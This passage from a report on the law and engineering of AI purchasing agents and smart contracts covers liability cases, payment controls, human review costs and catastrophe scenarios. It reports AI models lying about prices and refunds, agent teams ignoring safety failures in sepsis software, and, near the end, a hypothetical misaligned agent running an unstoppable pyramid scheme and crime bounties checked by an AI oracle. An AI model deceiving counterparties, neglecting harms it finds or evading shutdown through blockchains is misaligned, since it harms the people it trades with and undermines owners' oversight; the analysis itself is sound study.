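To identify the user, a court would consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The rules apply even to systems, such as AI models, that can produce different outputs from the same input. They don't legalize an unlawful bargain, so the onion contract Claudius nearly agreed to would still have been illegal.

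An optional article covers unexpected actions by software agents. If a seller's agent offers $1,000 laptops for $10 each, for example, the buyer can't rely on the offer when the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have known that the seller didn't expect it. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some of the law's drafters thought existing rules on mistake were enough. A dispute in Singapore shows how hard those rules can be to apply to programs.

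### Ether at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, placing about 98% of the standing offers that such traders make to keep a market active. B2C2 was another market maker. Its software set prices from the offers already on the exchange and could not work if there were too few. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the software, had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

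In April 2017 a series of automatic steps made that price real:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer read prices elsewhere and stopped making new offers.
2. Over six days, the existing offers ran out.
3. The exchange's software wrongly concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and began to buy ether for them at the best available price.
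4. B2C2's software found too few offers to set a normal price and used its fallback.
5. The exchange matched the two sides in 13 trades.

The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether, so the customers paid about 250 times that. B2C2 sold around 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a completed order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

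Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 was taking advantage of it. Four of the five judges disagreed. They held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contract. Even if the mistake had been about the terms, Quoine also had to show that B2C2 either knew of it, or ought to have known of it and had behaved improperly.

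Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Both sides' programs were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. The majority reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer tells it to do, so they examined what Boonen knew. They asked whether Boonen had written the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and had meant to profit from such a mistake. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that the price was mainly meant to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

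The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract forms. If Boonen had learned of the fault on 18 April and left the software running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Such a trader would obviously have thought there had been a malfunction, since B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

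The majority's approach is more predictable. Traders know a completed trade will stand, and they can agree in advance on a right to cancel extreme ones. But it gave B2C2 a windfall that no human trader would have offered. UNCITRAL's optional article is closer to Mance's approach, because it depends on what the other side should have known and doesn't require improper behaviour. It might still not have helped Quoine, since the parties' own agreement overrides the article and Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

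### When the model sets the price

The majority could examine Boonen's reasons because Boonen had chosen the number 10. If an AI agent sets a price, there may be no person whose reasons a court can examine. The model's developer knows nothing of the sale, and the owner may have written only "get the best deal you can". The trial judge in the Quoine case expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

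Suppose a buyer's agent identifies the $10 laptop price as the seller's error and buys 500. A human buyer who did this would probably lose the contract. If only human knowledge counts, the agent's owner may keep the laptops because the owner did not know about the error. Commentators quoted by the Singapore Court of Appeal had warned that automated trading could let its users escape the law on mistake in this way.

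A court could treat the agent's written reasoning as evidence of what its owner knew. That would be a big step, because UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges. Mance's test avoids the difficulty because it depends only on what a reasonable trader would have understood.

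If courts consider only what humans knew, owners also have a reason not to read their agents' records. Existing law partly prevents this, because courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. That rule would weaken the position of an owner who turns off alerts after the first suspicious bargain, but it might not apply to one who never checks the records.

Dishonest agents raise a similar problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 quoted a false price to a simulated supplier, no human had decided to lie. Under English law, a real supplier could probably still cancel the contract, because even an innocent false statement can be grounds for cancelling. But to win damages for fraud, the supplier would normally have to prove that a person knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

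### Who pays for a bad order?

Imagine a refrigerator with a faulty shelf sensor. It reports that there is no cheese, and the family's AI agent, which has permission to buy groceries, orders $2,000 worth. The family probably owes the shop the money. It can then try to recover it from several others, as this simplified table shows:

| Possible source of money | Usual argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
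| The shop | A right to cancel online purchases | EU and UK rules exclude food that spoils quickly |
| The refrigerator's seller or maker | The sensor was defective | A refund for the refrigerator may not cover the cheese |
| The company that supplies the agent | It should have questioned such a large order | Its terms may limit what it pays |
| The developer of the AI model | It trained the model carelessly | The family may have no contract with it |
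| A company that supplied data | Its data was wrong | The data may have been right and the agent may have misread it |

The family also has to show which part failed, and the companies hold most of the records. For $2,000 it may not be worth hiring a lawyer.

A customer might try to recover the money from their bank. US banks must usually refund most of an electronic payment that the customer didn't authorise, but not if the customer had given the person who made it access to the account. It is unclear how this exception applies to an AI agent, which is not a person. A signed mandate of the kind Google's payment protocol uses would at least show whether the agent had exceeded its limits.

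In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for harm from AI. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) notes that the Ministry of Justice supports the group and that a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. The statement is not binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out, but English judges have previously followed the group on whether cryptocurrency is property.

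According to the law firm Freshfields, the UKJT's statement starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, which means responsibility has to fall on people or companies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation among the existing rules that apply. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says the contract between the AI provider and the user often settles who bears a loss. Without a contract, whoever suffered the loss usually has to prove negligence. This is especially hard after a bad purchase, because English courts rarely award damages in negligence for money lost without injury or damage to property.

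Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. This seems fair to a developer whose model is used in thousands of products the developer has never seen. But the protection may shrink as tests make more harms foreseeable. Andon Labs, for example, reported that particular models lied about refunds, so the developers of those models would find it harder to call such lies unforeseeable.

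Businesses that use agents to deal with consumers have clearer duties. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A British shop that let one of the dishonest models handle its refunds therefore could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model's developer.

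A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could travel first and claim a reduced fare for bereaved relatives afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The British guidance is less help to a family whose own agent buys too much. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* reports that the CMA has so far focused on research and on guidance for businesses.

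### What product liability covers

A revised EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by defective software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as a stream of temperature data, can count as one of its parts. Several companies can be liable for the same harm, including the maker of the product, the maker of a defective part and, for goods from outside the EU, the importer. A maker can also be liable for a defect that arises later through an update or the software's own learning, if the product is still under the maker's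 control. The rules do not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. If a defect is likely but the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective.

However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only individuals can claim. A family can claim for food that spoils when a faulty update switches off their freezer, but not if their software agent orders $2,000 of cheese, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A shop can't claim for fish that spoils because of a faulty sensor, because the fish is business property.

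The directive does not cover most of the losses in this field, such as unwanted orders, wrong penalties and stolen cryptocurrency. A second EU proposal would have made it easier to prove ordinary negligence claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### When there is no owner to sue

All of these claims need a defendant, but some smart contracts have no owner and nobody can change them. Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum, pools deposits from many users so that outsiders can't easily match a deposit with a later withdrawal. Its developers gave up control of the main contracts in 2020. Two years later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the service, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million.

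Six users challenged the sanctions, which were imposed under a law that lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the unalterable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them. Even the developers could not shut out the North Koreans. The court also found that the programs were not contracts in the legal sense, because there was no other party to agree with. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

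The ruling concerns one sanctions law and does not cover smart contracts that somebody can still change. It also does not settle who must compensate a person who loses money. But its reasoning suggests that such a claim would be difficult, because a court can't order an ownerless program to issue a refund.

The people who wrote the program may still be prosecuted. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the Tornado Cash developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. A criminal case can deter other developers, but it does not necessarily return anyone's money.

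### Members who didn't know they were partners

American courts have been willing to regard the members of a decentralised organisation as partners. In US law, people who run a business together for profit can form a partnership without signing anything or even intending to. Each partner is then personally liable for the partnership's debts.

In November 2021 a hacker stole about $55 million from users of bZx, a lending and trading service, after tricking one of its developers into opening a malicious file. Some of the victims sued members of the organisation that ran it. In March 2023 a federal court in California let the case continue against people who held voting tokens, because the victims had plausibly alleged that the holders were in a partnership. Another Californian judge ruled similarly in November 2024 in a case about Lido, which lets people earn interest on ether. That case could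 proceed against three large investment firms that had bought Lido's tokens and allegedly helped to run it.

Neither ruling decided that the members had to pay. If a court finds that the members formed a partnership, though, the victims can usually try to collect the whole debt from a single partner, such as the richest, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. This helps victims, because investment firms are easier to find than anonymous programmers, but it is harsh on small holders, since someone who bought $100 of tokens and voted once could also face a claim for the whole debt.

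The case against Ooki DAO, the successor to the bZx organisation, also showed that a regulator can sue a group with no office. The US derivatives regulator delivered its court papers through the help chat on Ooki's website and posted them in its online forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the organisation, and in 2023 a judge ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website.

Members of a decentralised organisation can register it as a company, so that they normally risk only what they put in. Wyoming has allowed these organisations to register as limited liability companies (LLCs) since 2021. In return, the state gets a registered name and a local contact who can receive court papers.

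### A company with no people in it

An AI system can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, but a company can do both. In a 2014 article the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing US law might let a program control an LLC with no human members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The company's internal agreement commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
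3. The person leaves, and the agreement provides that the company will continue without members.

The company could then hold money, hire people and sue, and the program would in effect make its decisions. The US template for LLC laws normally dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the internal agreement can override this. Two companies could also own each other, so that each has a member.

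Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this could work but considered it dangerous. LoPucki expected companies run by programs to do best in crime, because prison can't deter a program. The company would also give the program a respectable identity, and customers might never learn that no human was in charge. If one state banned such companies, they could move to another that wanted the registration fees. LoPucki also noted that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. This has become more relevant since March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their real owners.

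The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed with Bayern's reading of the law, arguing that legislators never meant to give software the powers of a legal person through a gap in company law and that courts should not interpret the statutes that way. No court appears to have decided the point. There are also practical obstacles, since banks check the identity of the people behind an account, and someone has to file the company's papers and receive its mail.

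A supplier with an unpaid invoice would still be better off dealing with a company run by software than with an ownerless smart contract. Under UNCITRAL's rules, the program's orders would count as the company's own, so the supplier could sue the company and ask a court to seize its assets. But if the program had already spent the company's money, the supplier would have no human owner to pursue.

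## How can an automated contract or agent be limited, stopped or reversed?

A supplier can recover money from a program's owner only if the program has an owner who can pay. Preventing a bad payment is usually cheaper than recovering it, and may be the only option when settlement is final. Most available controls, such as spending limits and a second signature, are ones companies already apply to their staff. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls the aim of such controls "bounded autonomy". On this view, an agent that may do anything is of little use to a bank, and agents become more useful as owners find more actions they can safely hand over.

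An agent that buys food for a chain of ten cafés might normally spend about $2,000 a day. Each payment can go through several controls before the money leaves, and a few others can still help afterwards.

### Whom the agent may pay, and how much

The first control is to give the agent only the powers it needs. The café agent needs to order food but not to borrow money, sign a lease or sell the ovens, so its owner can withhold those powers. The owner can also restrict payments to a list of approved suppliers. Such a list would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's large gift to a stranger.

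A list of approved suppliers doesn't protect against an approved supplier who doubles the price or delivers bad fish. It also prevents the agent from buying from a cheaper seller it has just found, although being able to do so is much of the appeal of a protocol like x402. As a compromise, the chain could let the agent make small purchases from anyone but large ones only from suppliers on the list.

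Spending limits catch mistakes that the list misses, because they cap the damage whatever its cause:

largest loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices

If the limit is $3,000 a day and a manager checks the accounts every Monday, the chain can lose up to $21,000. Checking every day cuts this to $3,000. With weekly checks, the chain would have to lower the limit to about $430 a day to get the same protection, and the agent could no longer buy enough food. Noticing a problem sooner therefore often helps more than lowering the limit.

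A spending limit should cover the total as well as each payment. Knight Capital's software caused its losses through millions of trades, and a fault that keeps repeating a $5 order would never reach a $500 limit on single payments. Even a limit on the total misses slow waste, such as a few unnecessary boxes of napkins ordered for a café every week. It can also block a legitimate order, for example when a street festival doubles the café's sales.

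If an owner sets a payment limit only in the agent's instructions, the agent may lose or ignore it. The payment system can enforce the limit even then. On a blockchain, the wallet can be a smart contract that checks each payment against the owner's rules. Algithami describes ERC-4337, a standard for such wallets that separates the right to approve a transaction from possession of a single key. He also proposes a standard record of which rule allowed or blocked each payment, so that an auditor could later find out why a payment was made.

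A limit set in dollars requires a price for any token in the wallet other than dollar tokens, so it may depend on an oracle. At Moonwell's false price, a transfer of one cbETH would have counted as $1.12 against the limit instead of about $2,200. A limit on the number of tokens avoids this problem.

### Several signatures

For larger payments, the owner can require several signatures, as Parity's customers did. This protects against one stolen key or one dishonest employee. But each extra required signature makes the owner more likely to be locked out, because people lose keys.

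Suppose that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and a 3% chance of being lost, and that what happens to one key doesn't affect the others:

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can take the money | Chance that the owner is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 8.7% |

Requiring two of three signatures reduces the risk of both theft and lockout compared with a single key. Requiring all three makes theft almost impossible, but would lock the owner out about once every eleven years.

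The benefit of requiring several signers depends on their failing independently, as with the sensors in the fish container. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, and all three had misunderstood the same setting in the bank's software. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page on which its staff checked transfers. Several people signed, but they all relied on the same false display.

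Collecting signatures also takes time, so it makes little sense for a $40 bread order. Even for a large payment, it can delay a delivery when two of the three signers are on holiday.

### Waiting before a large transfer

A delay gives people time to catch what the signers missed. For example, the cafés' wallet could hold any transfer above $10,000 for 24 hours and alert a manager who can cancel it. This would catch most obvious errors, whether caused by a typing mistake, a planted instruction or a stolen key.

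A delay doesn't detect theft, so if nobody reads the alert, the theft still happens a day later. A delay also holds up legitimate payments, and a fisherman with a perishable catch may sell it to someone else instead of waiting.

Delays can prolong an emergency too, as the five-day wait did at Moonwell. A common remedy is to let changes that reduce risk take effect immediately and delay only those that increase it. The café chain could lower a spending limit at once but would have to wait a day to raise it. This rule might not have helped Moonwell, because the urgent correction was to raise the price of cbETH, which also lets its holders borrow far more against it. A program could not easily distinguish that correction from an attacker's attempt to inflate the price.

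### Sending doubtful cases to a person

With escalation, a person reviews only doubtful cases, such as an unusual price, a new supplier or a type of contract the agent has not made before. This avoids delaying every large payment.

Holding payments for review worked fairly well during an attempted theft in February 2016, when hackers sent orders to move $951 million out of the Bangladeshi central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank held back 30 of the 35 orders, partly because a word in an address matched a name on a sanctions list. This was partly luck, since the sanctions filter wasn't designed to catch ordinary theft. Another bank questioned a misspelling of "foundation", which saved a further $20 million, but the thieves still got $81 million.

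Review gets expensive when software makes a lot of payments. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 transactions a day and escalate 1% of them, and a person needs five minutes for each:

- 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 reviews a day
- 1,000 × 5 minutes = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours
- 83 hours ÷ 8 hours per shift = more than ten full-time reviewers

If the agents also work at weekends, the company needs about 15 people to cover seven days, before allowing for breaks or holidays. The total depends heavily on the share it escalates:

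| Share escalated | Reviews a day | Hours of work | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 | About 1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 83 | More than 10 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 417 | About 52 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 833 | About 104 |

At a labour cost of $36 an hour, each review costs $3. That may be cheap for a $5,000 order, but it is more than ten times the average x402 payment of about 26 cents. For payments that small, it makes sense for a person to review only totals and patterns.

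A company would be tempted to hire fewer reviewers, but two people could get through the 1,000 cases in a day only by spending less than a minute on each. If 100 of the 100,000 transactions are bad and the rule catches 80 of them, 920 of the 1,000 cases are fine, and a reviewer who approves everything is right 92% of the time. That reviewer has little reason to be careful, especially if the company measures speed.

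Something similar has happened with legal documents. In 2010 it emerged that an employee of GMAC Mortgage had been signing around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, roughly one a minute, without checking the facts in them. Doctors also learn to dismiss frequent warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts about drug safety. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant, but the habit of dismissing such alerts makes it easier to miss an important one.

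A company can reduce this problem by escalating fewer cases and giving reviewers better evidence. A reviewer who sees the last five prices from the same supplier can judge an order more easily than one who sees only the agent's explanation. The company can also add known bad orders to the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch. It also has to decide what happens if no reviewer responds. Cancelling the payment is financially safer, but it may leave a café without bread.

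Partial automation is already common. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Gong cites, found that 55% of British financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share of uses were fully autonomous. In the rest, people still have some part in the decision, and how well that safeguard works depends on how much attention they pay.

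### When agents check one another

A company that can't afford enough human reviewers may let AI agents check each other's work, but a team of agents can be less careful than one agent alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

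No software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no wasted treatment, the average cost would have been:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to weigh safety against cost, and teams gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave on another.

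The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for bystanders each leaving it to somebody else to help. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data. When they did find that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to another agent. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

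Mutual review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a safety requirements document written by the project manager. The safer software cost more to run because it treated more patients. In further tests, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

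These teams wrote software and proposals, and all the agents were Claude models, so the results apply only indirectly to purchasing. But a purchasing team could easily divide its work in the same way, with one agent finding suppliers, another negotiating and a third paying. Each may do its part correctly while none checks whether the cafés need 3,000 gloves. A lead agent won't fix every problem of this kind. In the shared food orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, a simple checkout rule worked much better.

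### Pausing a contract, and who holds the switch

If a bad transaction gets past all of these checks, the next defence is to stop whatever would follow it. Some smart contracts have a pause function, which blocks withdrawals or other actions until somebody lifts the pause. This is useful against a flaw that nobody foresaw, because the person who pauses the contract doesn't need to understand the flaw first, but it can't stop a theft that takes place in a single transaction. A pause also delays honest users, and a borrower who can't add collateral during it may face liquidation when it ends.

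Anyone who can stop a contract can also misuse that power. The operator of a lending service could block withdrawals to keep customers from leaving, or a thief who stole the operator's key could block them and demand a ransom. A contract that nobody can stop avoids these dangers, but its users have no help when it goes wrong.

To protect users from its own staff, Balancer allowed some of its pools to be paused only within a set period after launch. When an attacker exploited a rounding error in November 2025, the team paused the pools still within that period, but many of the older ones had passed it and could no longer be paused.

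A better compromise may be to let one trusted person pause the contract immediately, but only for three days, and to require several signatures and a delay for changing the code or moving any money. A thief who stole that person's key could then interrupt the service but not take the money. Users would still have to trust the people who hold the other keys, and those people would have three days to find the flaw that prompted the pause.

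### Freezing stablecoins

The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins have broader power than the operator of any single contract. Circle can blacklist an address, which prevents that address from sending or receiving USDC. Tether can do the same with its own token, and can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones, for example to the victim of a theft. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

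An issuer's freeze works even if the contract holding the tokens has no owner. In August 2022, after the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, Circle, which issues USDC, froze about 75,000 USDC at the sanctioned addresses. But an issuer can freeze tokens only while they are at an address it has identified, and automated payments move within seconds. Ether can't be frozen this way because it has no issuer. A freeze also doesn't return the money, since somebody must still decide who owns it.

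Almost all the value that passes through x402 is in USDC, so a single company, its issuer Circle, could freeze nearly any wallet that uses the protocol. This is useful if an agent has gone wrong. But if Circle freezes a business's wallet by mistake, the business's agents can't pay anyone in USDC from that wallet until Circle or a court corrects the error, however well the business has designed its own controls.

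### Europe's stop-function rule

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act requires one kind of smart contract to have a mechanism "to terminate the continued execution of transactions" and internal functions that can stop or interrupt the contract. The contract must also resist errors and manipulation, control who can use its functions, match the agreement it carries out, and allow its records to be kept after it stops. The seller of the software, or a business that deploys it for others, must assess whether the contract complies and sign a declaration.

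Article 36 covers only smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, such as one a tractor maker might use to give a repair firm access to engine readings. It doesn't cover a contract that pays for fish or lends cryptocurrency. It also doesn't specify who may use the stop function or when, so it leaves those decisions largely to the companies involved.

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Two months later, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), the Commission argued that terms such as "robustness" had no clear definition, that no agreed technical standards existed, and that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with blockchains whose records nobody can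 alter. Brando Benifei, who drafted the opinion, wants to keep the article because deleting it would remove minimum safeguards from automated data sharing.

The Commission's point about unclear terms is reasonable, but its point about blockchains is weaker. A blockchain's permanent record doesn't prevent a contract from having an off switch, as long as its programmers include one at the start. An off switch conflicts mainly with contracts that are meant to have nobody in charge.

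The deletion has not become law, so Article 36 still applies. A draft dated 29 May in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept the proposal to delete the article, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027 and that the two sides can negotiate only after that. The part of the package already in force since July changed deadlines in the AI Act, a separate law, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

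### Halting a whole market

A pause at one company doesn't help much when programs across a market are reacting to one another. US stock exchanges therefore stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they stop trading for the rest of the day. These halts, known as circuit breakers, give people time to find out what is happening. The exchanges used them four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

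A halt triggered by moves in the whole market won't catch a failure at one firm, such as Knight Capital's. It also keeps investors who urgently need to sell from doing so, and if they expect a halt, they may rush to sell first and deepen the fall. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% market move and ended it for the day after a 7% move. On the fourth day, trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened, and the regulator suspended the system that night. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

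Public blockchains generally have no circuit breaker, because nobody is in charge of all the places where a token trades. In October 2022, however, the operators of BNB Smart Chain stopped the entire blockchain after an attacker created about $570 million worth of new tokens. They could agree quickly because there were only a few dozen of them. The stop contained most of the loss but also interrupted every unrelated contract on the chain.

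### Undoing a contract

Stopping a contract doesn't settle what should happen to money and work already exchanged. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts strong or weak according to how hard it is to revoke or change them. Contract law has long had ways to cancel or change an agreement, but they rely on courts refusing to enforce it. A smart contract runs without a court, so the code keeps paying even after a judge has declared the agreement void.

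Marino and Juels (2016), in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, proposed building the legal tools into the code. They distinguish them by who makes the decision:

| Who decides | To end the contract | To change its terms |
|---|---|---|
| One party, using a right in the contract | Termination by right | Modification by right |
| All parties together | Rescission by agreement | Modification by agreement |
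| A court | Rescission by court | Reformation |

In every case, the code must stop carrying out the old terms, and only the people entitled to make the change may trigger it. The code must also pay for work already done under the terms it cancels, because otherwise the parties would end up in court anyway. If the contract sets a termination fee, the code must collect that too.

Buterin gives the example of a client who locks up $500 for a new website. Suppose the client has the right to cancel for a $50 fee and does so when the site is 40% complete. The code would pay the builder $200 for the work plus the $50 fee, return the remaining $250 to the client, and stop.

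Marino and Juels described two ways to end a contract on Ethereum. The first, a command called selfdestruct, deleted the contract's code, but Ethereum restricted it in 2024 and it no longer deletes existing contracts. In the second, which still works, the programmer includes a setting that marks the contract as cancelled, and the contract's other functions all check this setting before they run. To let the parties change a contract, the programmer can store a simple term, such as the price, as a number they can update. More complicated terms can go in a separate contract, and the main contract holds only its address. If both parties approve a new version, they replace the old address with the new one.

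The parties must plan for all this before they start, because they can't add an off switch to fixed code later. They also have to agree on how much work is complete, which code can't judge. In the proposal's sample code, even a court can cancel the contract only after the parties have agreed on that amount. A party could therefore block the court by refusing to agree, contrary to the proposal's own rule that only the court should control this power. An arbitrator could set the amount instead. Judges would also need keys and staff who know how to use them, and parties in different countries would have to choose whose court gets the key.

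### Getting the money back

None of these tools can retrieve money that has already left the contract. The recipient may agree to return it, as the owner of the trading bot did after Synthetix used a false price. Otherwise, someone needs the power to reverse the payment. The operators of a blockchain can do this by changing its rules, which is called a fork. The fork after the DAO theft divided Ethereum's users, and they never agreed on another to help Parity's customers.

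A later proposal would have made recoveries on Ethereum more routine by giving every request a standard format. Slaw's *blockchain nerds may one day need legal skills* (2018) noted that the proposal did not settle how to judge the requests, although its text relied on the word "reasonable". Other developers have suggested tokens that are reversible from the start, so that a panel could return a stolen payment. Forkast reports the objection that panel members might collude. Supporters reply that these tokens would be optional and that buyers would know the rule in advance.

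Making payments reversible also removes some of the certainty that attracts honest sellers to final settlement. If a panel can take back a payment within three days, a cautious fish supplier will wait three days before relying on the cafés' money.

Compensation avoids this because it leaves the original payment in place and covers the loss with other money. DiMatteo and Poncibò argue in *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies* that contract law still applies to smart contracts and that claims in court or arbitration remain likely after the code has run. Such claims can be slow even when the other side is easy to find. Some of Revlon's lenders kept about $500 million that Citibank had paid them by mistake, and it took the bank two years, until September 2022, to win the right to recover it.

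A company can compensate people for small losses faster if it keeps a reserve. In the review example, suppose each of the 100 bad transactions a day costs $200, for a total of $20,000. Reviewing the escalated cases costs about $3,000 and prevents $16,000 of the losses if the reviewers catch all 80 bad ones. The remaining $4,000 is four cents for each of the 100,000 transactions, which the company could add to its prices and pay out to whoever suffers a loss. This works as long as losses stay fairly steady. A single fault that affected 10,000 transactions on the same day would cost $2 million, which would take 500 days to collect at $4,000 a day.

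## Could unsupervised contracts lead to a catastrophe?

The failures so far have cost people money and left some shops short of food, but businesses recovered from most of them. A catastrophe would be much larger, or permanent. Researchers have described two ways one could happen. In the first, a harmful AI agent gets money and contracts that nobody can take away from it. In the second, agents do roughly what their owners want, but competition leads to a point where humans can no longer direct production and trade. Neither has happened, so the case for each rests on arguments, simulations and a few small incidents.

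### An agent that nobody can cut off

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that blockchains could make a harmful agent unusually hard to stop. Their reasons are that no central controller can block payments, records are permanent, accounts are pseudonymous (not tied to a real name), and smart contracts let strangers trade without trusting each other.

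An agent might do harm because it makes a mistake, because a criminal controls it, or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Marino and Juels's example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money.

They divide the resulting harm into three kinds. "Autonomy" means nobody can remove the scheme from the blockchain, so it may keep attracting victims even after somebody switches off the agent. "Anonymity" means investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an AI made it. "Automaticity" means the agent can use smart contracts to recruit helpers. It could offer a reward for a crime, and people might accept because the contract guarantees payment. They might not know that their employer is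 a program.

Allen and colleagues describe how AI could make such rewards practical. In their example, a contract offers money for vandalising the Washington Monument. The vandal chooses a red balloon in advance as the identifying detail and submits it to the contract in a coded form that hides it but can't be changed later. After flying a red balloon from the monument, the vandal reveals the detail. The contract then queries an AI model through an oracle to check whether news reports of the vandalism mention a red balloon, and pays if they do.

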